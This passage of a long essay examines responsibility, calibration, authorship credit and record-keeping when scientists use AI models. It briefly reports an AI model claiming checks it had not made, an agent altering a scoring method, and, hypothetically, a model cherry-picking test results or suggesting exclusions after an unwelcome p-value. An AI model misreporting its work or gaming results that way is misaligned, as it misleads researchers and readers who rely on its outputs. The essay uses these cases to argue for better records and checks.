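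One possible solution is to count the scientist and the AI as a single agent, for which the scientist answers. Some philosophers allow this if the human can notice when something goes wrong. Koskinen replies that a scientist would probably notice a seagull labelled as a toaster but could miss a subtler mistake. Andy Clark, another philosopher, drops the monitoring condition because people do not monitor their own memories either. Koskinen points out that science does not simply accept memory. Historians treat recollections with caution because they know how memory fails.

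She argues only that the accepted account of trust in science does not cover AI results, not that they are unreliable or that scientists should stop using them. She also sees no problem when AI suggests an idea and people justify it separately. For example, a reader can check whether a mathematical proof is correct by examining its steps, without knowing how the machine found them. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) notes, of a proof that the mathematician Terence Tao had discussed, that there is currently no way to recover the machine's route to its answer.

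### Does responsibility require understanding?

The dispute turns on premise 4, that nobody can take full responsibility for an instrument without understanding how it works. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, points out that "taking responsibility" could mean either of two things:

- having a full understanding of how the system produces its outputs;
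- being able to design, monitor and control the system so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures.

Koskinen's argument depends on the stricter meaning, full understanding. Peters thinks this standard is too demanding, and gives the example of a parent with a three-year-old son. The boy's brain is more complex than any existing AI, and the parent often cannot tell why he acts as he does, but is still commonly liable in law for damage the boy causes.

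Researchers do not have full access to their own thinking and may be unaware of assumptions that influence it. Peters argues that if responsibility required full understanding, they could not take responsibility even for their own conclusions, which would be absurd. Scientists compensate for this through outside checks such as methodological training, reporting guidelines and attempts to reproduce results, and developers can test and constrain opaque models in comparable ways. Peters also worries that requiring full understanding would excuse the companies that build AI, because they could claim that nobody understands their products.

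The parent example shows only that people can be liable for something they do not understand. A parent who pays for a broken window is not vouching for what the child says, but authors do vouch for their results. The comparison with researchers' own minds is stronger because it concerns the reasons for believing a scientific claim.

Koskinen responded in May 2024, in a piece that *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) quotes at length. She argues that scientists must give other scientists what they need to judge whether a conclusion is valid, but do not have to expose everything in their heads. If a team has sorted data into categories, someone must be able to describe the basis for the categories and explain the criteria for individual cases. A researcher who used opaque AI to sort the data cannot do that, and software that analyses the AI's decisions afterwards does not supply the missing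 reasons.

She also denied that her view excuses developers. They can be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for building tools for which they cannot take "informed epistemic responsibility". Likewise, a journal's byline rules can settle who is to blame for an error even if no author was in a position to know whether the result was right.

Peters answered in June with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. The specialist points to the deposits that support the diagnosis and cites training on thousands of scans and an excellent record. If that is a sufficient public justification, software can provide a similar one for an opaque classifier. It can highlight the parts of the image that most influenced the output and report the model's training and accuracy. Developers can then test the explanation by masking those parts to see whether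 performance drops, or by checking whether other explanation methods highlight the same parts.

Peters concedes that no single method is foolproof and that current ones may still need much improvement. He also thinks that reliability alone is not enough, and that developers should validate their models, design them with scientists, monitor them, and provide explanations that reflect accurately enough how the models work. On this view, trust and responsibility come in degrees, and research with opaque AI may deserve somewhat less trust than research by people alone.

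Peters is more convincing on full understanding, which nobody demands of human scientists. But Koskinen can still reasonably demand that someone be able to give reasons for the result that others can examine. Whether an author can do this depends on what the AI did. Koskinen's main example is a classifier that sorts more data than people could check, so its output is itself the evidence. A language model is just as opaque, but when it writes an analysis program, people can inspect the program. Lange and colleagues could discover the altered scoring because it was in the code. An author who puts in the time and skill to check such a program can answer for the analysis in both Koskinen's sense and Peters's. The author is in a weaker position if the model itself judged thousands of interview transcripts.

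AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, may be a counterexample even where the AI's output is the evidence. *Of opaque oracles* uses it to argue that depending on AI poses no new problem for theories of trust in science.

### Neither a thermometer nor an expert

Calling AI an instrument makes human authors answerable for it, but does not by itself give scientists the same grounds for believing its output as they have for believing a thermometer. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) compares deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, with other things scientists rely on.

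| What scientists rely on | Why they can believe it | Why deep learning differs |
|---|---|---|
| A Geiger counter or thermometer | A physical process connects the reading to the world | A learned mathematical function produces the output, with no direct physical link to the subject |
| A computer simulation | People know the principles behind the procedure and when they apply | People can write down the function but cannot state the principles it has learned |
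| A human expert | Others can examine the expert's evidence and reasoning | Nobody can directly examine the model's reasons, if it has any |

The physical instruments show that opacity is sometimes harmless. Seventeenth-century astronomers did not understand how their lenses magnified, yet Duede holds that they had good grounds for believing what they saw, because the same physical process operated every time. This is a difficulty for Koskinen's premise 3, since no trusted person could have explained Galileo's telescope either. Users of simulations do need to know the principles, but they can rely on a calculation that is too long for anyone to check, because each step follows a method that mathematicians have justified.

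Someone who relies on experts may be several people removed from the reasons for a claim. A physicist, for example, can accept a theorem on the word of a respected mathematician whose proof has passed peer review. But Hardwig insisted that such a chain of authority "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". If the only reasons for a claim are inside an opaque model, the chain doesn't end with such a person.

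Duede argues that a good record does not make up for the lack of an explanation. Nobody counts all the failed attempts to train a model, so the record of deep learning in general is unknown. A particular model may do well on test data that resemble its training data and then fail on rare cases, which are more common in some real data than in the test data. Models with equal test scores can also behave differently in use. By contrast, Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends the argument that a sound record can justify trust in AI that nobody can explain.

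Duede argues that scientists can have good grounds for relying on deep learning, but of a new kind, which might come from studying models by observation and experiment, as scientists study nature. The paper appeared days before ChatGPT, and language models have since complicated the comparison with experts because they state reasons in words. A reader can examine a model's derivation as if a person had written it, but a model's statement about what it did is less useful, as Schwartz found when Claude reported checks it had not made.

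### Calibrating something that keeps changing

If AI is a tool, researchers can be expected to calibrate it. A thermometer's user can test it in melting ice and boiling water and then trust the readings in between. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, explains that this procedure assumes a fixed relation between the quantity and the reading, and uncertainty that users can describe in stable terms. In an instrument that learns, the relation depends on the training data and on its developers' choices, which users often cannot inspect. Two such instruments may measure the same quantity in systematically different ways.

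Žliobaitė is mainly concerned with systems built for a specific task, such as inferring a physical property from an image. A general-purpose model may correct a paragraph and later derive a formula, and doing well at one task is little evidence that it will do well at the other. Its developer may also replace it before the project ends.

The software around the model matters too. Lange and colleagues tested 14 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that lets a model edit files and run commands, on five research tasks. Differences between harnesses were small, but none was best throughout. One harness, OpenCode, ranked lowest with GPT-5.6-Sol and highest with Opus 5. In the mathematics experiment, where Pi changed the scoring, another agent, Codex, followed its instructions so strictly that it never adjusted the training settings after changing the algorithm. A laboratory would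 therefore have to calibrate each combination of model, software, instructions and task.

Even the 14-way comparison was not a calibration, because it measured a paper's quality by an AI reviewer's score. Lange and colleagues treat that score as a proxy for how good a paper would seem to reviewers, not as evidence that the paper is correct. Calibration is also easier when errors are consistent. Astronomers could subtract a colleague's personal equation because it was roughly constant, but no standard correction would have fixed both the uncertainty estimate that Claude trimmed and the formula it took from the wrong physical system.

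Researchers can calibrate an AI system for a particular use. Before it analyses the real data, they can give it simulated data with a known effect, and other data with none, much as the brain-imaging researchers used scans of people at rest. They would keep the model version, software and instructions fixed, run the test many times to estimate an error rate, and repeat it if anything changed. This goes beyond what ICMJE asks of authors, but it is an ordinary precaution with any other instrument. Calibration works best for repetitive analyses. For a new calculation like Schwartz's, researchers could test the model on related problems with published answers, but they would still have to check the calculation itself.

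## The case for naming AI as an author or contributor

A laboratory that calibrates its AI model knows which version it tested, but readers of the resulting paper may not know that the laboratory used AI at all. Some researchers therefore want papers to name AI as an author or as a contributor with stated tasks. Databases index papers by author, so anyone can list a person's papers, compare them, and recheck them all if one result turns out to be false. Nobody can do that for a contributor named only in a footnote or not at all.

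The gap also affects research on science itself. Lepori, Andersen and Donnay (2025), in *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics*, note that people who study science through its publications use the byline to measure contribution, collaboration and responsibility. If a researcher gets statistical help from a model instead of a colleague, the database shows a smaller team and no record of the model. Lepori and colleagues offer this as a possibility to test.

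### Unnamed statisticians in drug trials

The best precedent comes from drug companies, which have often left people who worked on a trial out of the published report. Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2007), in *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials*, measured how often this happened in 44 company-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees approved in 1994 and 1995. They compared each trial's protocol, the plan submitted to the committee, with the published paper. They counted someone as a ghost author if that person had written the protocol, analysed the data or written the paper but was not named as an author, as a member of the study group or writing committee, or in the acknowledgements.

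They found ghost authors in 33 of the 44 trials, or 75 per cent. The figure rose to 91 per cent when they added trials in which someone who had earned authorship was only thanked in the report. In 31 trials, the ghost authors they identified were statisticians. Five protocols named their writers, all company employees, none of whom appeared anywhere in the published papers. One of the five had been promised a place on the byline in the protocol.

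The missing names mainly hid that the data analysts worked for the company that hoped to sell the drug. In 26 protocols the company stated that it would run the analysis or write the report, and no protocol gave the clinical investigators any part in the analysis. Only one of the 44 papers carried a conflict-of-interest statement. Readers could often see that the company was involved, since 28 papers listed at least one employee as an author, but they could rarely tell who had analysed the data.

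Gøtzsche and colleagues did not reanalyse the trials, so they cannot say whether papers with ghost statisticians contained more errors. Their sample was also small and is now old. *A portrait of commissioned literature*, a more recent study of articles that companies pay for, notes that estimates of ghostwriting vary with the method. One estimate, based on a list that emerged in a lawsuit, suggested that firms hired by Pfizer had managed 18 to 40 per cent of the articles about its drug Zoloft.

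Two earlier surveys that relied on authors' own reports found ghost authorship in only 11 and 13 per cent of papers. They covered other kinds of article, which may explain part of the gap, but authors also have reasons not to admit to ghost authorship. Gøtzsche and colleagues did not have to rely on authors' reports because an ethics committee held the protocols. Editors have no such document for most AI-assisted research, because the authors keep the record of what the model did.

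In *Authors, Ghosts, Damned Lies, and Statisticians*, a commentary on the study, Wager (2007) argued that contribution statements make ghost authors easier to spot. If a statement lists nobody for data analysis, an editor can ask who did it. This would work less well for AI, because the person who prompted the model can claim the analysis, leaving no gap for an editor to notice.

Another weakness of the comparison with AI is that a company statistician had an employer with a stake in the result, whereas a model that analyses a drug trial usually does not. Naming the statistician would have warned readers about a motive, but a model's name would mostly alert them to a possible source of error, which is useful if someone later finds a fault in the model.

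### Recording what AI contributed

Several proposals would name AI without making it an author. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) proposes extending the CRediT roles to show how much AI did at each stage of a study and how independently. Under the standards in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026), authors would state the model's exact version, settings and date of use, and name the person responsible for verifying each of its contributions. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, some of whom built the AI scientist system Denario, also want a way to recognise AI's contributions without assigning it moral or legal responsibility.

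Ross King (2026), whose team built Adam, a robot that ran its own experiments on yeast genes, holds in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that credit is meant to record who or what caused a discovery. If an AI came up with the decisive hypothesis and the paper names only people, he argues, the published history of the discovery is false. King would credit an AI when there is evidence that the discovery would probably not have happened without its contribution. The AI would get a permanent, citable identity in the list of contributors, with a measure of how much it did and how independently it acted, and human guarantors would still vouch for the paper.

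A similar standard can rule out AI authorship. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes a project in which an AI agent spent far more time on a piece of scientific software than the physicist supervising it. But the physicist made the three most important interventions, including finding the correct formula, whereas any capable coding agent could have fixed the bugs. The paper therefore reserves authorship for the human and recommends publishing a log of the supervision. Bray and colleagues describe Claude's help as "not decisive", which suggests that it would not meet King's standard either.

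Crediting models only for decisive ideas would do little to help people trace faults. A model that ran one routine test in each of a thousand papers would deserve hardly any credit for any of them, but a flaw in the test could affect them all. King recognises that a single defective model could spread the same hidden mistake through thousands of outputs, and separately asks authors to record the model, its version and the date of use, which matters more for scrutiny than the credit does.

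### Rachel So and the AICID registry

In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2026) gave an AI an academic identity. They named it Rachel So, an anagram of "e-scholar", and set up a Google Scholar profile for it. From March 2025, Rachel So published more than ten papers on subjects such as AI authorship and peer review. The first version used software for summarising research literature, and the second used an agent based on Claude 4.5. Journals and preprint servers would not have accepted the papers, so the team put them on an ordinary web server, where Google Scholar indexed them.

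People seem to have taken Rachel So for a human, even though each paper stated that So was an AI scientist. The Google Scholar profile did not make this obvious. In August 2025 an editor at *PeerJ Computer Science* invited So to review a manuscript, apparently without realising that So was an AI, and the team declined. Ten days later a Swedish bachelor's thesis cited one of the papers, and the team thinks the student probably did not know either. The team had considered a name such as "Rachel AI-Generated", but expected prejudice against AI to distort the experiment.

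Two of the three researchers then proposed a way to tell AI authors apart from people. Vidal and Monperrus (2026), in *AICID*, describe an identifier modelled on ORCID but reserved for AI. It would work as follows:

1. A human operator logs in with an ORCID account and registers an AI system. The operator's identity stays linked to it.
2. The registry issues a permanent number and a public page giving the system's name, its underlying model and version, its operator and its works.
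3. When the operator submits a paper, the journal asks for the number, looks up the record and stores both the number and selected details with the article.
4. Databases copy this information, so that users can find or filter out papers by AI authors without reading them.

Vidal and Monperrus have built a prototype and want a non-profit organisation to run the registry. They do not ask journals to accept AI authors. A journal that bans AI authors could use the number to reject their papers automatically, which would give operators a good reason not to supply it.

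### Recalling a faulty model version

Suppose a developer finds that version 3.1 of its model mishandles a common statistical test. In a trial that compares two groups of patients and measures each patient five times, the model counts every measurement as a separate patient. Measurements from one person resemble each other, so five of them carry less information than measurements from five people. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the variance of each group's average is 1 + (4 × 0.5) = 3 times what the model assumes. The test then produces false positives about 26 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent.

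Suppose also that 100 published papers relied on version 3.1 for their statistics. Twenty list the model and version, 30 list only the model, and 50 don't mention AI. An editor looking for the affected papers can find the first 20 by searching for the version number. Searching for the model's name also finds the 30, but mixed in with papers that used another version or used the model only to correct the English. The editor would have to write to all of their authors to tell these papers apart, and would still miss the 50 that don't mention AI.

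With an identifier, the editor could search the registry for every paper linked to version 3.1 and contact the operators through their ORCID records. If all the authors who mentioned AI had also registered it, the search would find their 50 papers without the editor having to sort through the others. The editor would still have to find out which of them involved repeated measurements, because an AICID record does not list the analyses a model performed. The search would also miss the 50 papers with undisclosed AI use.

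Even this result is optimistic. AICID is designed for AI systems that write papers, and many of these authors would see the model as a tool and never register it. Vidal and Monperrus also let operators decide whether a new model release needs a new number. An operator who kept the old number when moving from version 3.0 to 3.1 would have papers from both versions under one identity. The editor could separate them only if each article's record included the version that produced its results.

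The version is therefore the essential information, and journals could collect it in a searchable software field without naming AI as a contributor. A contributor's identity adds another way to link papers, since an editor who finds one bad analysis can look up everything else the same system and operator produced.

### A conference that required AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025, required every paper to have an AI as its first author and allowed people as co-authors. Its organisers, most of them at Stanford University, argued in *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) that existing norms encourage researchers to hide or play down what AI did.

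*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The conference received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete. Three AI models reviewed each complete paper, and the organisers invited human experts to assess the 79 with the highest scores and accepted 48. The 174 complete papers with lower scores had no expert human review, so listing AI as first author did not guarantee much human scrutiny.

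Authors had to declare how much of the work AI had done at four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, analysing the results, and writing the paper. They chose from four levels:

| Level | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| A | At least 95 per cent human |
| B | 50 to 95 per cent human |
| C | 50 to 95 per cent AI |
| D | At least 95 per cent AI |

Bianchi and colleagues could compare papers because everyone answered the same questions, which is rarely possible with free-text acknowledgements. Authors reported level D at all four stages for 23.3 per cent of submissions but only 14.9 per cent of accepted papers. People tended to do more of the early work and leave more of the analysis and writing to AI. The figures are the authors' own estimates, and the comparison includes only 48 accepted papers.

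The organisers also ran a program that searched the web for every reference in every submission, using its title and other details, and flagged any it could not match. Only 111 papers, about 44 per cent, had no flagged references. Some flags may have been false alarms, since real but obscure works can be hard to find online. But authors reported that models had invented many references, and having human co-authors had not kept such references out of the submissions.

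None of this shows that naming AI led to better checking. Every paper had an AI first author, so there was no comparison group without one. The organisers chose to check the references, and could have run the same program on papers written by people alone. They also introduced AI reviewers and detailed checklists at the same time, and the participants wanted to try AI-led research. A high rate of flagged references might reflect careless referencing, a sensitive program or both.

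A proper test would put deliberate errors into a set of papers and give reviewers one of two versions, identical except that one names the AI in the byline and the other mentions it only in the methods section. If reviewers found more of the errors when the AI was in the byline, that would show that naming it improves scrutiny. Comparing AI-written papers with human-written ones would not isolate the effect of naming, because the papers themselves would differ. *AiraXiv* (2026) describes a 2025 conference that received 82 AI-generated and 32 human-written submissions, but the authors had not been assigned to the two groups at random.

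In August 2026 the Agents4Science website still listed only the 2025 conference. Other organisers, from Lossfunk and the Indian university BITS Pilani, announced a successor, CAISc 2026, for July 2026 in its *Call For Papers* (2026). The conference accepts papers with an AI as the primary author, or with substantial AI support from the first idea to the manuscript, and adds a checklist of where people intervened. Authors remove their names before review, so the byline cannot influence the reviewers, and any benefit at that stage would have to come from the checklists.

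### Sanctions, false identities and publicity

Critics object that naming an AI is of little use because nobody can punish it. King accepts this, and most supporters of naming would still hold people responsible and use the AI's name only to identify its work. The proposal to name the person who verified each AI contribution would make responsibility more specific, because an editor would know whom to ask about a faulty analysis. But it would not show that the person had checked the analysis properly.

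False identities are harder to deal with. Vidal and Monperrus cite a case in which someone published an AI-generated article under a real researcher's name without the researcher's knowledge. They propose linking every AI to a verified human, but note that ORCID may require only a confirmed email address. Anyone who created a false ORCID account could then register any number of AI authors. Monperrus and colleagues therefore want ORCID to strengthen its checks on people. Even an operator using their real identity could abandon an AI identity after a retraction and register another, although both would be visible under the same ORCID account.

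Names can also serve as advertising. In *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?*, Gøtzsche complained that "good names give papers credibility", and recalled a colleague saying that in his country a paper's authors mattered more than its methods. Drug companies had an incentive to keep their employees' names off papers, because a report that seemed to come entirely from clinicians was better marketing. AI developers have an incentive to get their models named when the models do well. Anthropic published Schwartz's account of wanting to list Claude as an author on its website, and is supporting CAISc 2026's prizes of $2,000 in Claude credits for each of three papers.

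Supporters could answer that a full record would be poor advertising, since it would list a model's retracted papers alongside its successes. That answer depends on authors reporting routine and embarrassing uses as readily as impressive ones. Naming the model in a searchable contributor list instead of the byline would also reduce the publicity without making the model's work harder to trace.

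## The case for recording the work and testing the result, whoever is credited

A searchable list of contributors, human or AI, still ties scrutiny to names. Some researchers would rather separate scrutiny from credit, by having scientists record how they reached a result or by having other people test it.

The principle is older than AI. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) used the term universalism for the norm that scientists should judge claims by impersonal criteria, "whatever their source". He was thinking of the scientist's race, nationality, religion and class, and remarked that a Nuremberg decree could not invalidate the Haber process for making ammonia. He was describing a norm that scientists professed, and he knew they often broke it.

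### Why medical editors wanted to replace authors

In the 1980s two American medical researchers, John Darsee and Robert Slutsky, turned out to have published many fraudulent papers. Colleagues who had done little or none of the research had accepted authorship. Leash recounts in *Is It Time for a New Approach to Authorship?* that some of these colleagues disowned the papers when questions arose. One of Darsee's papers described a family with an unusual heart condition, including a 17-year-old father of four who would have been 9 or 10 when he fathered the first. The published family tree showed this, but neither the editors nor the reviewers noticed.

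ICMJE issued its first authorship criteria in 1985, partly to stop these "gift" authorships, but the practice continued. In a 1994 survey that Leash cites, first authors reported what each of their co-authors had done on 184 papers. By their account, 26 per cent of all authors had made no substantial contribution to the intellectual work, and 6 per cent had made none to any of the six main tasks. Being named as an author was therefore weak evidence that someone had checked anything.

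Rennie, Yank and Emanuel (1997), in *When Authorship Fails*, argued that authorship suited papers with one author. As teams grew and their members specialised, it became harder to tell who deserved credit and harder still to tell who was responsible. They proposed dropping the word "author" and listing everyone who took part as a contributor, with a published description of their work. Some contributors would also vouch for the whole work as guarantors. This would remove the distinction between authors and the people thanked in the acknowledgements. Under this system, the women who programmed for population geneticists in the 1970s would have appeared in the same list as the geneticists.

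Richard Smith, the editor of the *BMJ*, liked the idea and offered to print such lists. But Rennie and colleagues expected guarantors to "organise, oversee, and double check" the work, and Smith (1997), in *Authorship is dying*, wondered how one person could do that for a study combining molecular biology, statistics and economics. He suggested that a guarantor might be more like a government minister, who answers for a department without having done its work. If an AI model carries out an analysis, a guarantor of Smith's kind can take the blame for a mistake but is unlikely to find it without double-checking the work.

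Contributorship started slowly and later became common in biomedical journals, according to *Credit and Recognition for Contributions to Data-Sharing Platforms*. But journals added it to authorship instead of replacing authors. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* points out that contribution statements can help investigate suspected error or fraud because they show whom to ask. They are less useful when a model did the work, because its account of what it did may be wrong, so investigators would need a record made at the time.

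### Three ways to record AI's part

*Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating AI use as a "research object" instead of arguing about whether AI is an author or a tool. The term already exists for a package that holds the data, software and workflow behind a result. For AI use, the package should contain at least the model and version, its settings, the prompts and logs, the outputs, and a record of what people changed afterwards.

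Binkyte and colleagues tried this on a literature review. People read the papers and wrote notes on each one. The model then grouped the papers and drafted text from the notes alone, with instructions to flag any claim the notes did not support. The software logged each step and calculated a hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. A one-page card summarising the package lists the model as Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and states that the authors verified every claim and reference. Readers must take that statement on trust or repeat the work. The researchers present the package as a demonstration and acknowledge that someone still has to study whether reviewers find it useful.

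Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, offers a vocabulary for AI's part in a text. An author rates a document, a section or a single paragraph on six scales:

- **Form:** how much the wording changed after a first version existed, from F0 (not at all) to F4 (restructured throughout).
- **Generation:** how the text came about, from G0 (a person wrote it) through G2 (a simple prompt) and G4 (a long conversation) to G5 (an automated series of steps).
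- **Evaluation:** who reviewed it, from E0 (nobody) through E3 (a person reviewed all of it) to E4 (independent or repeated checks).
- **Intent:** what the AI was for, from I1 (correcting language) through I3 (new text) to I4 (ideas and argument), with I0 for no stated purpose.
- **Control:** who directed the work, from C0 (a person) to C4 (a largely autonomous system).
- **Traceability:** whether anyone could reconstruct the process, from T0 (no record) through T3 (full logs and drafts) to T4 (a record that outsiders can verify).

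The scales are separate because neither how polished a text is nor how much of it AI wrote shows how thoroughly a person reviewed it. Xexéo produced the article itself in a long conversation with an AI system and rated it F4, G4, E3, I4, C2, T3. These ratings show how hard the scales are to apply. E3 is supposed to mean that a person reviewed the entire text, but Xexéo justifies it by a review of the structure and main claims. Xexéo also rates the article's traceability T3 here but T2 elsewhere in the article. Xexéo warns that authors may not be able to tell neighbouring levels apart, which would make the codes look more rigorous than they are.

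The third proposal covers research as well as writing. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* proposes that papers sort AI's contributions into standard categories, such as suggesting hypotheses, analysing data and writing code, and name the person who must verify each one. Software would keep the record automatically, because nobody can write up afterwards what an AI agent did when it tried 10,000 configurations overnight. The record would also link each conclusion to the analysis and data behind it, so if someone corrected the data, the software would flag every conclusion that depended on them.

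### What "AI was used" leaves out

Suppose a hospital sends text-message reminders to half of 420 patients, chosen at random, and two researchers, Osei and Lind, ask an AI model whether the reminders worked. They report that 16 per cent of the reminded patients missed their appointments, compared with 25 per cent of the others. The p-value is 0.03, which means that if reminders had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3 times in 100. They write in the acknowledgements that "AI was used in the data analysis".

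A record that combined the three proposals might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | 420 patients, 210 in each group; hash of the data file |
| Model | Model X, version 2.4, with settings; used on 14 May |
| Prompts | At 10:02, a request to compare the groups; at 10:11, a question about whether to leave anyone out |
| Run 1, 10:05 | All patients: 38 of 210 reminded patients missed appointments, against 53 of 210 others; p = 0.08 |
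| Exclusions, 10:12 | The model suggested leaving out 20 patients, 10 in each group, whose appointments the hospital had moved |
| Run 2, 10:16 | Remaining patients: 32 of 200 against 50 of 200; p = 0.03 |
| Code and outputs | Both programs and their full results, with hashes |
| Human changes | Osei deleted a sentence claiming that reminders save money |
| Who verified what | Osei: code and text. Lind: the 20 exclusions, against the booking system |
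| AI's part in the results paragraph | F3, G2, E3, I3, C2, T3 |
| Access | Code and logs for everyone; patient data for editors on request |

The one-line statement omits the model version, the code and the names of the people who checked it. More seriously, it omits run 1, where the first comparison missed the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers asked about exclusions only after seeing that result.

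Leaving out the 20 patients may have been right, since someone who never heard about a new time would probably miss the appointment anyway. But six of the ten patients excluded from the reminder group had missed their appointments, against three of the ten excluded from the other group, so the exclusions made reminders look better. Readers can dispute the exclusions if they see the record, but they wouldn't know there was anything to dispute from the acknowledgements alone.

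The ordered list of runs is the field that would reveal the problem. Xexéo's codes describe the paragraph, so they would be the same without the exclusions. The verification map shows that Lind confirmed the facts about the 20 appointments, but not whether it was fair to drop them at that stage.

### Proofs that need no trust

The other approach is to test the result and ignore how anyone reached it. The argument for this is strongest in mathematics, where a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering the steps, without having to trust the author. *Deductive proofs* (2012) connects this with the origins of proof in debate, where opponents had no reason to take anything on trust.

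A transferable proof from a machine is therefore as good as one from a person. Formal verification goes further by having a computer check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). People still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims.

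*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* extends the argument with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how scientists discover an idea and how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, and nobody rejects the structure for that reason. When neural networks at the AI company DeepMind found patterns in the mathematics of knots, the networks' opacity did not matter because mathematicians then proved the theorems. Most sciences have no equivalent of proof, so the paper calls for records of the work to help justify results in those fields.

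Even in mathematics, some arguments depend on how their author produced them. Easwaran discusses a quick test of whether a large number *N* is prime. The mathematician picks a smaller number at random and does a calculation with it. Every smaller number passes if *N* is prime, but at most a quarter of them pass if it isn't. The chance that a non-prime passes 20 random trials is therefore at most (1/4)²⁰, or less than one in a trillion.

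A single failure proves that *N* is not prime, and anyone can confirm it by repeating the calculation. Twenty passes are good evidence that *N* is prime, but only if the author picked the 20 numbers at random. A dishonest author, or an AI model rewarded for finding primes, could search for 20 numbers that pass and report only those. Readers who repeated the 20 calculations would get 20 passes but would not learn how the author had chosen the numbers.

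### What the output cannot show

The hospital's result has the same weakness. Anyone who reruns the second program will get p = 0.03, because the arithmetic is correct. But the meaning of a p-value depends on how many analyses the researchers tried and how they chose the one they reported. If they make 20 independent comparisons and none of the effects is real, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

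The main ways of testing a result therefore settle different things:

| Test | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Whether every step of a proof follows | Whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper |
| Automated reference check | Whether a cited work exists | Whether the work supports the claim |
| Rerunning the code | Whether the reported numbers follow from the data | Whether the researchers dropped other runs, chose the data to suit, or made the data up |
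| Replication with new data | Whether the effect appears again | Why the first result differed, if it does not |

The first two need only the finished paper or proof, so they work as well when authors hide their use of AI. Binkyte and colleagues cite a count of 100 references to non-existent works in papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted in 2025. An editor can catch such a reference without knowing whether a person or an AI invented it.

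Rerunning code requires the authors to share it, along with the data. Rerunning the work is also simpler when the model wrote a program than when the model itself produced the measurements, for instance by sorting free-text answers into categories. A program should give the same output each time, but a language model may not, even with the same prompt and settings. Researchers who use a model to sort answers would have to repeat the sorting several times and report how much the results varied.

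Replication depends less than any other test on how the original work was done. Anyone who doubts the 20 passes can try 20 new numbers in moments, but replicating the hospital's result requires a new trial. Even if reminders do cut missed appointments from 25 to 16 per cent, a second trial with 200 patients in each group would reach p < 0.05 only about six times in ten. One failed replication would therefore not show that the first result was wrong, and a record of the 20 exclusions would be much cheaper than a third trial.

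### Cost, secrecy and records nobody reads

Records also cost money. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* concedes that heavy documentation could shut out small research groups and concentrate AI-assisted science in rich institutions. It suggests subsidies, gradual adoption and automatic logging. Automatic logging would make records easier to write, and two researchers could easily keep a table like the hospital's. Logging would help less with checking the records, and small groups are also the least able to pay for replications.

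Confidential data are a harder problem, because hospital logs may contain patients' details and security researchers' logs may describe unpatched software flaws. Binkyte and colleagues propose tiers of access. A reviewer might see a summary and the hashes, while a trusted auditor would see logs with the sensitive parts removed. The auditor could use the hashes to confirm that the files have not changed since the authors hashed them, but not to detect whether the authors had deleted run 1 beforehand. Only a record outside the authors' control, such as one the AI provider or a repository kept from the start, could rule that out.

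A log of 10,000 steps is too long for a person to read, so *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* recommends automatic checks on everything, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full review of the most important claims. Random sampling is less likely to catch rare errors. A sample of 100 steps has about a 63 per cent chance of including a faulty one if 1 per cent of the steps are faulty, but only a 1 per cent chance if a single step is. That single error could still be a wrong formula that ruins the paper. Another model could read the whole log, but someone would have to check that model's work too.

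Binkyte and colleagues would record less, including the interactions that materially influenced the reported results and leaving out exploratory ones. This is sensible for someone who asked a model forty questions and used two of the answers. But the hospital's researchers could honestly describe run 1 as exploratory, and the record would then lose its most important line. A rule that let authors omit conversations but never an analysis of the study's data would prevent this, though the record would be longer.

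A complete log may still not explain why a model took a step. The model may have suggested the exclusions because the hospital had moved the appointments or because of a disappointing p-value, and the reason it gives may not be the real one. The real reason hardly matters for this decision, because the booking system shows whether the hospital moved the appointments, and the times in the log show that the suggestion came after run 1. The log is less help with alternatives the model never wrote down, such as leaving out patients who had changed their phone numbers. Someone has to try a different choice on the data to find out whether it would have changed the result.

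## Does disclosing AI use change which papers are examined?

A record of what an AI model did helps only readers who know to look for it. Under the present rules, readers learn that AI was used from the authors' disclosure. If editors and reviewers looked harder at papers that disclosed AI use, disclosure could direct scrutiny to the work that needs it, even without listing AI as an author. But many authors do not disclose, and there is little evidence that readers respond to disclosure by checking more carefully.

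### How much AI use goes undeclared

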